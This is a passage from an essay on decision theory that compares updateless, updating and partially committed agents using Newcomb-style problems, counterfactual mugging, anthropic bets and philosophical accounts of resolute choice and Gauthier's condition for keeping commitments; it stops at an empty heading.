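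A defender of constant preferences can still say that the original Paul cared only about whichever copy he was going to become. Christiano doubts there is any fact about which copy that would be, but he regards the remaining dispute as a verbal one over whether Paul's preferences change, or stay fixed on "the real me" while the meaning of that phrase changes.

The examples persuasively describe how a lot of people feel, which is all Christiano needs. Other minds could care equally about every copy, or only about their own experiences, without reasoning incorrectly. The duplicated Paul also shows that people's self-concern narrows even when everyone involved exists, so a defence of the split has to cover more than the non-existence of excluded worlds.

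Christiano next replaces the stubbed toe with money that Paul would spend on improving the world. In the two-city case, Paul's preferences now stay the same after he hears the bell. He would still give up $1 so that his counterpart could have $2, since the counterpart would spend it equally well. With a single city, where the bell either rings or does not, Paul might care only about people in the world he turns out to inhabit, or he might continue to care about people in both possible worlds. Christiano observes that intuitions vary, and that many people's also depend on whether the bell was a matter of chance or of logical necessity. Most people are at least somewhat inclined to care only about this world. The two-city case therefore supports stable altruism between people who exist, but it does not establish that altruism must extend to people in merely possible worlds.

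Christiano nevertheless concluded that his altruistic preferences were roughly stable in this wider sense, but his indexical preferences were not. Indexical preferences are those an agent can state only with a word such as "I" or "here".

### Transparent Newcomb

Christiano's main test is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box always contains $1,000. The large box contains $10,000 if a very accurate predictor foresaw that the player would leave the small box behind regardless of what the large box contained. Otherwise it is empty. The player sees that the large box is empty.

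After looking, an updating player takes the small box under either causal or evidential decision theory, because the only remaining choice is between $1,000 and nothing. Before looking, the same player would have wanted to commit to leaving it. A follower of evidential decision theory could have done better by not looking, because leaving the small box is good news about the large one only while its contents are unknown. Such a player would therefore pay to avoid seeing the contents, even when looking is free.

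Under the split rule, the choice depends on how the player would use the money. Suppose the predictor is perfect and getting nothing scores zero. A player whose policy is to leave the small box gets $10,000 and never sees an empty large box. A player whose policy is to take it gets $1,000. The other-regarding part is therefore 10,000α for leaving and 1,000α for taking. The self-regarding part counts only cases in which the large box is empty, so it is 0 for leaving and 1,000(1 − α) for taking. The total for taking is 1,000, so the player leaves the small box when 10,000α is more than 1,000, or when α is above 0.1. A player who would give away a fifth of the money leaves the small box, while one who would spend it all on himself takes it.

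Christiano compares the selfish player to the creature at midnight. Before looking, the player cared about every version of himself in proportion to its probability. On seeing the empty box, he stops caring about the versions who see a full one. He would have paid to prevent this change, but Christiano doesn't think this gives him any further reason to leave the small box now, just as the creature on Tuesday has no reason to make art. Christiano does not think reflective stability is much of an argument for leaving the small box.

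One reader of the argument pointed out that the versions of the player who see a full box gain nothing when he leaves the small one. They would have had the $10,000 anyway, and his policy only makes it more likely that they exist. This matters more for the self-regarding part than for the other-regarding part. An altruist can prefer that $10,000 go to a good cause, regardless of which version of him has the money. A selfish player has to decide whether it is good for him that a luckier version of himself exists in his place, and ordinary self-interest gives little guidance on that.

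### Inside the prediction

An updating agent that suspects it is being simulated can act as if it were applying a discount, and Christiano uses the same suspicion to explain why an altruist might leave the small box. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the player in detail. One simulated player sees an empty large box and another sees a full one, and what they do determines whether the real player's large box is full or empty. A player who sees an empty box can't tell whether he is simulated or real.

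A selfish player in this position still takes the money. If he is simulated, leaving it would benefit only the person outside, about whom he has stopped caring, and if he is real, he gains $1,000. An altruist reasons differently. Let s be the probability of being inside the simulation, and suppose that simulated money does no lasting good and that the simulated player who sees a full box leaves the small one. If the altruist is inside, leaving the small box means that the real player gets $10,000 instead of $1,000. If the altruist is outside, it costs $1,000. Leaving it is better when

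9,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

which means an s above 0.1. At even odds the expected gain is $4,500 and the expected loss is $500. This altruist has updated on everything there is to know and still makes the updateless choice.

The argument depends on both whether the player is being simulated and why. A reader objected that the player might be inside the mind of a predictor with the opposite rule, who fills the large box only for people who would take the small one. In that case, taking the small box helps the person outside. If the two kinds of predictor were equally likely and the stakes were the same, these effects would cancel, leaving only the chance that the player is real, which favours taking the $1,000. An altruist therefore needs a prior over reasons for being simulated, and may be badly wrong about it.

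Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that an altruist would never fully update, because whenever it matters what someone would do on seeing X, the person who sees X might exist only hypothetically, in somebody else's reasoning. Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory would then all recommend the same acts for people without indexical preferences. Christiano only partly adopts this position. He thinks directly about his preferences over worlds that he "knows" do not exist, but he justifies this largely by his uncertainty about whether his own world is the real one.

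As with the discount, an agent that learned the predictor had simulated nobody would stop suspecting that it was being simulated, but it would keep any basic concern for people in excluded worlds. Dai's split must rely on that basic concern to apply to every reliable predictor.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* notes that some of the main objections to updating assume an agent that cares about others in its epistemic situation as much as about itself, and considers it strange to let such a preference determine how one forms beliefs. The split avoids this criticism because both parts of the utility function use the same prior and evidence, and differ only in which worlds they count. But the essay also remarks that the excluded world does not exist, which applies to strangers there as much as to oneself, so someone who finds this decisive will want to update both parts.

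### What counts as selfish

The split also assumes that it is clear which outcomes are self-regarding. Copying makes this unclear, as *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) shows with a bet. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and two if it lands tails, each in an identical closed room. Each person may buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If there are two people, they reason alike, so both buy or neither does. The problem is to find the highest price, x, that a person should pay.

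For someone who wants to maximise everyone's total winnings, a policy of buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, or 1 − 1.5x, because there are two winning tickets on tails. The highest acceptable price is 2/3 of a pound. Someone who cares about average winnings counts the gain on tails only once. Buying is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, or ½ − x, and the highest acceptable price is half a pound.

Armstrong labels the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, the machine is equally likely to create either of them. A "physically selfish" Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so a loss to Snow White on heads does not count. Buying is worth −¼x + ½(1 − x) to her, and she pays up to 2/3. A "psychologically selfish" Sleeping Beauty also ignores the other person on tails, but on heads she cares about whichever of the two exists, since they are mentally identical. Buying is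 worth −½x + ½(1 − x) to her, and she pays up to 1/2.

An earlier version of Armstrong's theory gave one half as the only answer for selfish agents. The LessWrong user Beluga challenged this in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* by imagining a gnome placed in each room before the toss, which adopts the goals of any human who appears there. A human is twice as likely to appear in a given room after tails as after heads. A gnome that sees one should therefore assign tails a probability of 2/3 and advise paying up to that price. Armstrong later accepted the argument for one kind of selfishness and rejected the idea that only one kind is genuine. In ordinary life, where a person has a single body and a single continuous memory, the two kinds lead to the same choices, so we cannot tell from everyday usage which one "selfish" means.

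A comment under Beluga's post adds the case of an agent that cares about everyone's total winnings, but only in worlds where it exists. An altruist becomes such an agent if it updates the other-regarding part of its utility function as well as the self-regarding part.

| What the agent cares about | Highest price for the ticket |
|---|---|
| Everyone's total winnings | 2/3 |
| Everyone's average winnings | 1/2 |
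| Its own winnings, physically selfish | 2/3 |
| Its own winnings, psychologically selfish | 1/2 |
| Everyone's total winnings, but only where it exists | 4/5 |

The agent in the last row buys at a price of 75p. Under the prior, a policy of buying at that price costs the people the machine creates a combined 12.5p on average. The agent makes this mistake because it ignores the loss on heads whenever someone else bears it. This example supports Dai's decision to leave the other-regarding part unchanged, and unlike the button problem, it involves no predictor.

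The two kinds of selfishness also combine differently with concern for others. An agent that gives equal weight to total winnings and psychological selfishness will pay at most 60p, while one that gives equal weight to average winnings and physical selfishness will pay at most about 57p. Therefore α does not determine how an agent bets unless the kinds of altruism and selfishness being mixed are also specified.

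Psychological selfishness has an odd consequence if the agent updates on who it is. Before learning her name, a psychologically selfish person pays up to 50p for the ticket. If she learns that she is Sleeping Beauty, she can rule out the heads world that contains only Snow White, and her price rises to about 67p. It would rise by the same amount if she learned that she was Snow White. She therefore knows in advance that she will value the ticket more whichever name she learns, yet she will not pay the higher price now. According to a reply in the same discussion, the puzzle disappears if she remembers that both people's decisions are linked, and a shared benefit would create a similar puzzle for physically selfish agents.

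More generally, it is unclear when a world fits the agent's observations. One reader of Armstrong's early draft noted that we seem to live in an infinite universe, where everything that can happen does happen somewhere. If the self-regarding part keeps every world in which somebody has the agent's evidence, it may never exclude any world, which would make the split rule fully updateless. The agent can avoid this by keeping only worlds in which a particular individual has the evidence, as physical selfishness suggests. But it then needs a rule for who counts as that individual after copying or teleportation. Under the strictest rule, the agent would not care even about the person who wakes up in its bed tomorrow.

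## Committing with respect to some facts and updating on others

Under a discount, every excluded world loses the same share of its weight, whatever evidence ruled it out. Partial commitment is more selective. The agent updates on some of the facts it has learned and stays committed to its earlier plan with respect to the rest. Let o be everything it has observed, and let G be the part of o that it conditions on. The agent finds the policy π that maximises

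E[U | G] = Σ_w P(w | G) · U(w, π)

and then does π(o). If G is empty, this is expected utility under the prior, and the agent is updateless. If G contains everything in o, the agent updates. In between, a world that conflicts with G gets no weight, while a world that conflicts only with the rest of the evidence counts as much as it did before.

Facts outside G can still guide what the agent does, as in Dai's urn, but the agent doesn't use them to compare policies.

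Partial commitment can correct a bad prior in a case where the discount could not. Consider again the agent whose prior gave a probability of 0.4 to the rival predictor, who rewards people for refusing the mugger. Suppose this agent conditions on which predictor it has met but not on how the coin landed. Once it meets the mugger, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so it pays. By its original prior, however, refusing was worth $4,000 and paying only $2,970, so an agent that trusted that prior would expect to lose $1,030 by conditioning on the predictor's identity.

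The choice of zero point for utility no longer matters, because adding a constant k to every utility raises E[U | G] by k under every policy. But conditioning on G still leads to bad choices if the agent's policy affects whether G is true. A hitchhiker who conditions on having reached town still keeps the money, and someone who conditions on holding Fallenstein's button still presses it. Both would do better to condition only on facts that their policy cannot affect.

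### Why the rules do not form a line

Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, says that partially updateless rules form a lattice rather than a line. With a discount, the agent with the higher λ is always more updateless. In a lattice, some pairs of rules can't be ranked this way, although for any two rules there is a third that is at least as updateless as both.

Suppose one mugger tosses a penny and another tosses a dime, each for the usual stakes. Both coins land tails, and both muggers ask for $100.

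| The agent conditions on | Penny mugger | Dime mugger | Value before the tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither coin | Pays | Pays | $9,900 |
| The penny | Refuses | Pays | $4,950 |
| The dime | Pays | Refuses | $4,950 |
| Both coins | Refuses | Refuses | $0 |

An agent that conditions on the penny is neither more nor less updateless than one that conditions on the dime, because each uses a fact that the other leaves out. If the dime mugger raised the prize to $20,000, conditioning on the penny would become the better rule by the prior, with an expected value of $9,950 against $4,950, but it still wouldn't be more updateless.

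With ten coins, an agent can choose among 1,024 sets of coins to condition on. It could also condition on a combination, such as whether the penny and the dime landed the same way. This excludes half the worlds but leaves each coin as likely to have landed heads as tails, so the agent pays both muggers. Two coins alone have four possible results, which can be sorted into groups that the agent tells apart in fifteen ways, each giving a different rule.

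### The cut-off rule

The most common way to choose G is by date. The agent conditions on everything it knew at some time T and on nothing it learns afterwards.

An updating agent would turn itself into an agent of this kind. At T, it has already conditioned on its knowledge G, so it would most like its future self to follow the policy that maximises E[U | G]. Nesov's contract binds the agent in a single game, whereas an agent that could rewrite its own program at T would bind itself in every later game, including games it had never heard of. It would then pay Omega after tails as long as it had not learned the result by T.

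A causal decision theorist has a second cut-off, based on what it can still influence. Suppose such an agent rewrites itself at 7:00 and later faces Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examined it at 7:01, the new program takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. If the predictor examined it at 6:59, the new program takes both boxes and gets $1,000, even if the predictor foresaw the rewriting, because by 7:00 it was too late to affect that prediction. The new program is called "Son of CDT", after causal decision theory. An evidential decision theorist who doesn't yet know what is in the box has no reason to make this exception, because having a program that takes one box is evidence of a favorable prediction even if the prediction came first.

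### A coin that decided the colour of the sky

The cut-off rule and full updatelessness lead to different choices when the evidence is older than the agent. In an example from Fallenstein, Omega explains that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. The sky is blue, and Omega asks for $100.

Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so the colour is part of G for every date on which the agent could have bound itself. Paying was worth −$100 on all of those dates, so an agent that follows the cut-off rule refuses. A fully updateless agent pays, because it gives the green-sky world its original weight of one half. This makes paying worth $4,950, even though no one has ever evaluated the choice without already knowing the sky's colour.

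In 2010 Fallenstein thought that refusing was right. The best argument for paying in the ordinary mugging was that one would have wanted to bind oneself beforehand, and here nobody had ever had a reason to want that. Fallenstein illustrated the point with a second story, in which Omega gives an AI a button. A million years ago, Omega calculated a remote digit of pi. If the digit was even and Omega predicted that the AI would not press the button, it destroyed the Earth immediately. If the digit was even and it predicted that the AI would press, it turned the star Alpha Centauri purple. If the digit was odd, it built a device that will destroy the solar system if the AI presses the button.

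Let V be the value of the Earth lasting indefinitely and M the value of the last million years. Before anyone knows the digit, a policy of pressing is worth ½V + ½M and a policy of not pressing is worth ½V, so the prior favours pressing. But the AI's builder can see that the Earth exists and that Alpha Centauri is not purple, so the digit must be odd. An AI that pressed would destroy everyone to secure those million years in a world the builder knows is impossible. Fallenstein concluded that the builder should let the AI use what the builder already knows, which amounts to a cut-off at the time of building.

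By 2014 Fallenstein had changed position and would pay even in the sky-colour mugging. One reason was that even if the coin had landed the other way and nobody ever saw a blue sky, Omega could still have worked out how blue-sky people would answer, without simulating them in enough detail to make them conscious. It usually does no harm if merely possible people wrongly conclude that they are real, because nothing depends on what they conclude, but in this game $10,000 does. Actual and merely possible people reason in the same way, so actual people cannot conclude that they are real without merely possible people concluding it too. Fallenstein's other reason was the button problem.

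Neither reason is decisive against the cut-off rule. An agent that went into suspension with a cut-off already in place would not condition on holding the button, so it would not press it. The agent can also agree that its answer would have mattered under a green sky and still refuse to pay, because it never expected at any point in its life to gain by paying. The opposite answer requires holding that an agent should choose by a prior from before it existed. Fallenstein's argument about merely possible people makes this view easier to picture but doesn't show why the agent should accept it.

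A commenter on Fallenstein's 2014 argument questions whether there was really nothing to be uncertain about. People knew that the sky was blue, the commenter says, but they did not know what this implied until Omega explained its rules. The commenter treats the connection between colour and payoffs as a logical fact, and argues that if the agent has committed not to update on such facts, knowing the colour makes no difference. The commenter still thinks the agent should refuse, since refusing would only change which situation leads to the demand.

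A calculation also supports refusal, for a different reason. Suppose the agent knows that the sky is blue and thinks it equally likely that Omega asks for money under a blue sky and rewards people under a green one, or the reverse. A policy of paying under either colour is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. A policy of paying only under a green sky is worth ½ × 10,000 = $5,000, because the agent can still get the reward but never has to pay. The better policy is therefore to refuse under the blue sky it sees. To get the updateless answer here, an agent has to leave both the colour and what it implies out of G.

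### Betting on a digit of pi

Omega can use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent may have to treat such a fact like a coin toss, even after working out the answer.

The argument concerns a program that assigns 50% probability to the millionth digit of pi being odd. The program lacks the resources to calculate the digit but must write a successor that will have them. If the digit is even, Omega will ask the successor for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega will pay $10,000, but only if the successor would have paid had the digit been even. All gains and losses go to the original program. Writing a successor that pays when asked is therefore a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The bet's expected value is $4,950, so the program should write a successor that pays despite having a proof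 that the digit is even.

To an agent with such a proof, the request looks like a demand for money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4. If the agent never wants to change its earlier decision, it must keep a fixed "logical prior", a set of weights for mathematical statements that it continues to use even after proving or refuting some of them. Ordinary probability theory does not supply these weights, because it assigns probability 1 to whatever follows from the axioms. To apply the formula E[U | G], we must therefore let w range over mathematically impossible worlds that the agent could not rule out at the time.

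One commenter thought the game was not well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega needs to know what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but an agent that checks correctly will never verify that an odd digit is even. Another suggested that Omega could read the agent's program. If the program calculates the digit and has a separate instruction to pay when the result is even, Omega can see that instruction without running the calculation.

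A third suggestion was that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. When the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both trivially true, but one may follow from the agent's program in far fewer steps, and Omega can use the one with the shorter proof. This fails if the digit is so easy to calculate that both statements have short proofs. One reply was that the agent would then have known the digit from the start and never wanted to commit. On this view, an agent with a cut-off treats a very easy sum like the colour of the sky and refuses to pay.

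Commenters also disagreed about whether a mathematical discovery is the same kind of evidence as a coin toss. Some saw no difference. One of them imagined a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, so that not knowing the answer feels exactly like not knowing what is in the safe. Another commenter argued that an agent learns from an ordinary observation where it is among the possible worlds, but learns from a calculation which worlds are possible. That commenter was inclined not to pay. The difference is real, but it does not answer the argument about the successor, which only requires that the program be willing to bet on the digit before calculating it.

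Such a commitment is harder to carry out than one about a coin, because an agent might calculate the digit by accident while working out its best policy. One remedy is to define the cut-off as a number of computing steps. A version of the agent with few resources chooses a program, and a version with more resources runs it. Dai, who had proposed something similar in 2011, saw no good way to choose the number of steps. If it is too low, the agent's mathematical probabilities may be very poor and it may commit itself to something terrible, but if it is too high, the agent learns facts that it could have profited from by staying uncommitted to either answer.

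*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related difficulty for logical inductors, which are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they calculate. The agent can take $5 or $10 and knows the value of a bit that a powerful predictor does not know. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward R if the predictor expects it to take $5 when the bit is 0. If both values are equally likely, a policy of taking $5 when the bit is 0 gains ½R and costs ½ × $5 on average, so it is better whenever R exceeds $5. But an agent that updates on the bit being 0 compares only the $5 and the $10, and takes the $10. The essay lists this lack of updatelessness about computations as one of its two obstacles.

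### Learning and coordination

Soto treats the digit of pi as one example of a trade-off that an agent faces with every fact it might learn. If the agent lets its decisions depend on the fact, it can adapt to the world it is in, but it may stop cooperating with the versions of itself that would have found the opposite.

Soto suggests imagining a quiz in which the host asks whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. If the prize is $1,000, knowing the digit is worth $500, because a guess would win half the time. In Soto's version of the mugging, the payment is $100 and the prize is also $1,000, so a policy of paying is worth $450. An agent that is equally likely to face either game, and must use the digit in both or in neither, does slightly better by using it. But an agent that foresees both games can resolve to answer the quiz correctly and to pay the mugger whatever the digit is,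 and so get both gains. The trade-off is therefore serious only when the agent can't foresee how a fact will matter.

Standard decision theory suggests that information can't hurt an agent on average, since the agent can ignore it. Blackwell's theorem, a central result here, compares sources of information by how useful they are. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) point out in *Value of Partial Information* that the theorem applies to people who maximise expected utility and know how the signals relate to the facts (the information structure). An agent facing unforeseen games doesn't know this. The mugging also violates another assumption, that the payoffs don't depend on what the agent would do with the information. An updating agent that is sure to learn the digit before the mugger arrives loses the $450, because Omega can predict that it will refuse.

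Yudkowsky objected in a comment that Soto made updateless agents sound afraid of learning. He argued that an updateless agent can learn anything, because it reacts to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and restated the problem: the agent must use its prior to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which facts. If the prior is poor, the agent may give up useful information or leave itself open to exploitation.

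An agent doesn't avoid the problem of choosing G by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. Suppose it has learned that the digit is even and the mugger is asking for $100. If it decides whether to use the digit by everything it knows, using the digit and refusing is worth $0, while ignoring the digit and paying is worth −$100. It will use the digit every time, which makes it an ordinary updating agent. If it judges by the prior, ignoring the digit is worth $450 and it pays, but it could have made that decision without learning the digit. If it judges by only some of what it knows, those facts are its G, and it needs some earlier way of choosing them. Soto makes the same objection to keeping dangerous information in a sealed part of the agent's mind, since somebody still has to decide what goes in and what may come out.

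### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One reader of Soto's essay proposed a simpler division, in which the agent updates on what it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still cooperates with predictors in the more familiar problems. It loses money when Omega bets on a digit of pi, but the reader accepted this because such games should be rare.

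| The agent conditions on | Coin toss learned after T | Colour of the sky | Digit of pi calculated after T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| What it knew at T | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Its calculations | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Everything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The lattice also leaves the reader's rule and the cut-off rule unordered. An agent following the cut-off rule uses the colour of the sky but not the digit, and one following the reader's rule does the opposite.

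Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of logic and truths of fact. The reader replied that the line is clear enough in practice, because one can specify a prior over universes and let the agent update on whatever it calculates internally. This defines a rule, but the rule is not always attractive. An agent that reads the digit in a printed table has only observed it, so it doesn't update and pays the mugger. If it then calculates the digit to check the table, it refuses to pay, although it was already nearly certain of the answer.

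Soto was more concerned that other agents might not observe the same division. Some might expect to profit by committing before they think about their opponents, as players sometimes do in the game of Chicken, and an agent that updates on all its calculations would then give way to them. The reader suggested that such an agent could protect itself by making a separate commitment when it needed one. But it would have to do so before thinking much about the situation, so it would have little idea which commitment to make. Soto therefore doesn't expect any simple boundary to suit every prior. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes letting an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. But for the possibilities it already has in mind, the agent must still choose what to condition on before it knows which facts will matter.

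## Keeping a commitment only when it benefits the one who keeps it

Partial commitment selects among the facts an agent has learned. Another way to limit commitment is to keep it only when it benefits the agent who keeps it. An agent following this rule can pay the driver but refuse Omega, because the hitchhiker benefits from being someone who pays and the person who has seen tails does not.

### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

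Abram Demski drew this distinction in a 2018 forum post, *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In "all-upside" cases, an agent that decides from its earlier point of view is itself better off. Demski's example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor foresaw. If the agent does this calculation before choosing, it treats the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by general reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that commits to taking only the closed box before doing the calculation gets $1,000,000.

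In "mixed-upside" cases, such as the counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes exist. Paying is the better policy only if the prior probability of heads, p, satisfies 10,000p > 100(1 − p), which means p must be above about 0.0099.

One reader replied that the gain goes to a different possible self in both cases. The important difference, in this reader's view, is that the person Omega asks for money exists whatever they do, whereas in Agent Simulates Predictor, acting differently can make the agent's present situation impossible. Demski agreed and added that an all-upside commitment replaces some possibilities with definitely better ones, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

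Let π be the committed policy and π₀ the policy of an updating agent. The commitment is all-upside if U(w, π) is at least as great as U(w, π₀) in every possible world w and greater in some. It is mixed-upside if π has higher expected utility than π₀ under the prior but does worse in at least one world. An all-upside commitment has at least as much expected utility as updating under any prior.

The hitchhiker's case meets the stricter definition only if the driver is never wrong:

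| Policy | Driver judges correctly | Driver misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Refuse | −$1,000,000 | $0 |

If the driver can make mistakes, refusing to pay would be better in some worlds. Paying is still the better policy as long as she is wrong less than about 49.97 percent of the time, but it is now a gamble. Averaging over the driver's mistakes before comparing the policies would make paying all-upside again, but averaging over Omega's coin in the same way would make the mugging all-upside too. The distinction therefore depends on which uncertainties one averages over first.

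Demski suggested handling the two kinds of case with different mechanisms, giving firm guarantees in all-upside cases and a messier compromise in the others. The compromise is hardest to find when Omega uses a mathematical fact, such as whether a very large number is prime. Like Dai, Demski saw no natural point at which the agent should stop applying rules of thumb about prime numbers and commit.

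Another reader tried to avoid this difficulty with an agent that searches for short proofs, a predictor that can find longer ones, and a fact whose proof is longer still. The agent proves that the two possible results of paying add up to $9,900, finds nothing better, and pays. But it pays only because it cannot work out what would happen if it refused. That would require knowing that the predictor cannot prove or disprove the fact, which the agent cannot establish with short proofs. All-upside cases don't have this difficulty, because the agent only has to recognise the better policy.

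### Sophisticated, resolute and wise choice

Philosophers and economists had already debated when to stick to a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves a person badly, although each looks sensible when the person makes it.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will want at each later point, discards any plan they would abandon, and adopts the best of the rest. A resolute chooser adopts the plan with the best overall outcome and then carries it out. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) illustrates the difference with Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without wrecking his ship. A shortsighted Ulysses sails towards the song and hits the rocks. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and stays away from the coast. A resolute Ulysses listens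 for a while and then leaves through willpower. In the myth he has his crew tie him to the mast, which serves the same purpose as Nesov's contract.

If Omega explains the mugging before the toss, a sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse to pay after tails, so it cannot adopt a policy of paying. Unless somebody offers it a contract, its expected payoff is $0. A resolute agent plans to pay, expects $4,950, and hands over the $100 if the coin lands tails. But if it first hears of the game after the toss, it has no plan to carry out. Resolute choice therefore works much like the cut-off rule, with the cut-off at the moment the agent adopts its plan.

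Edward McClennen, the philosopher who developed resolute choice, placed a limit on it. According to a passage that Etchart-Vincent quotes, being resolute is feasible if the self that makes the plan and the self that later carries it out both have good grounds to expect a gain. The traveller meets this condition both in the desert and in town. In the mugging, the earlier self expects to gain, but the self that has seen tails can only lose. McClennen's resolute agent may therefore have no more reason to pay Omega than an updating agent.

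In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz explains that, on McClennen's account, a resolute agent keeps to its plan because adopting the plan changes how it later evaluates its options, so it no longer wants to deviate. Rabinowicz considers this a useful form of self-control but not a requirement of rationality. He holds that whether a decision is rational depends on the beliefs and values the agent has when making it, a view that resembles what philosophers call time-slice rationality.

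He compares a person at different times to a married couple who share their assets but spend independently. If the two disagree about the odds, a bookmaker can sell different bets to each and make a guaranteed profit from the household. Better coordination would help them, but neither has made an irrational choice. The comparison fits the mugging fairly well, since the agent's later self gets nothing from the earlier self's plan. It fits the hitchhiker less well, because the traveller in town is alive only because of the plan.

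As a compromise, Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, proposed "wise choice". Let F be the set of policies that the agent expects it would actually carry out if it adopted them. The agent adopts the policy π in F that maximises

Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

A sophisticated chooser assumes that adopting a plan has no influence on later preferences. A resolute chooser treats a series of decisions as a single choice of plan made at the start. Wise choice drops both assumptions. Someone who reliably keeps resolutions has many policies in F and can choose like a resolute chooser, while someone who doesn't keep them will choose like a sophisticated one.

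Under wise choice, a strong-willed agent should therefore plan to pay in the mugging, but a weak-willed one should not. This is sensible advice about planning, but it does not settle whether an agent that has seen tails should pay, because an agent that can either pay or refuse still needs a reason to choose one.

### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives a rule for this later decision. It begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart, and who would both do better by harvesting together. The farmer whose crops ripen first will get help only if he sincerely assures his neighbour that he will help in return. But he is about to retire to Florida, so once his crops are in, returning the help would take effort and bring him no benefit. If he knows he will then see no reason to help, he cannot sincerely give the assurance, and he harvests alone.

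Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. For Gauthier, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible. Its benefits come from the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. A farmer whose way of deliberating lets him honour assurances can give them, and so gets help with his harvest.

This doesn't mean that he should honour every assurance. When the time comes to act, let K be the value the agent now expects from the best act that keeps the commitment. Let N be the value the agent believes it would have had if it had made no commitment at all. The rule is:

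If K ≥ N, choose the best act that keeps the commitment. Otherwise, choose the best act available.

The agent keeps a commitment if doing so leaves it at least as well off as if it had never made the commitment. An updating agent would instead compare keeping the commitment with breaking it. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for an important interview. They may break the promise, because they would have been better off not making it. But someone who offers $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50 must still pay the $100 if the object is worth at least $100 to them, because they would have done better with a lower offer but not with no offer. Anyone known to break agreements that they later considered too expensive would have trouble making new ones.

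Gauthier applies the same rule to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next day that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives before you have to drink. Gauthier thinks you should drink, because you are better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than if you had never formed the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this conclusion completely counterintuitive.

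Gauthier's example of a threat involves two neighbours who share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane decay. Suppose that, for the second neighbour, maintaining the lane alone is worth −2 and losing the use of it is worth −5. If the threat fails and the second neighbour carries it out, they end up with −5. If they had made no threat, they would have maintained the lane alone and ended up with −2.

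| Commitment | Keeping it (K) | Never having made it (N) | Gauthier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver on reaching town | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| Drink the toxin | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $0 | Drink |
| Let the lane decay after the threat fails | −5 | −2 | Do not carry it out |
| Pay Omega after tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out deterrent threats after they fail, but here he withdrew that defence for isolated threats. A rational agent that accepts his condition knows it will not carry out such a threat, so it cannot sincerely make one.

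Bratman, who also defends sticking to plans, considers how the agent will see matters when the plan is over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he generally advises against changing a plan if one will later regret the change. This advice helps a person tempted to spend their retirement savings, but it gives the traveller no reason to pay, because someone who is safe in town and has kept $1,000 has nothing to regret. Gauthier's condition does give the traveller a reason to pay, because it takes account of what the commitment has already achieved.

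### What the refusal costs

One version of the harvest story closely resembles the mugging. If the first farmer returns his neighbour's help, he has a 0.8 chance of ending up with 8 and a 0.2 chance of being unlucky and ending up with 0. Harvesting alone is worth 5. An assurance to help whatever happens has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so it looks worth giving. But if he is unlucky, K is 0 and N is 5, so under Gauthier's condition he should break his word.

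The neighbour can foresee this. Harvesting alone is worth 9 to the neighbour, while helping is worth 10 if the farmer returns the help and 0 if he doesn't. If the farmer keeps his assurance only when he is lucky, helping is worth an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the neighbour refuses. The farmer ends up with 5 instead of an expected 6.4.

An agent that follows Gauthier's condition refuses to pay in the mugging, which costs it $4,950 in expectation under the prior, the same amount an updating agent loses. In the hitchhiker's case, it keeps the whole gain of $999,000.

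The condition can also make an agent worse off for learning something. If the farmer had to return the help before finding out whether he was lucky, K would be 6.4 when he acted and he would keep his word, so the neighbour would agree to help. The farmer would be willing to give up as much as 1.4 to avoid finding out until he had returned the help.

Gauthier considered a rule that would avoid these losses, under which an agent honours a commitment if making it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. He had once accepted this rule, but later argued that someone who carries out a failed threat ignores what they have since learned, which is that the threat made their life worse, even if it was a good bet beforehand.

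### Policies and past benefits

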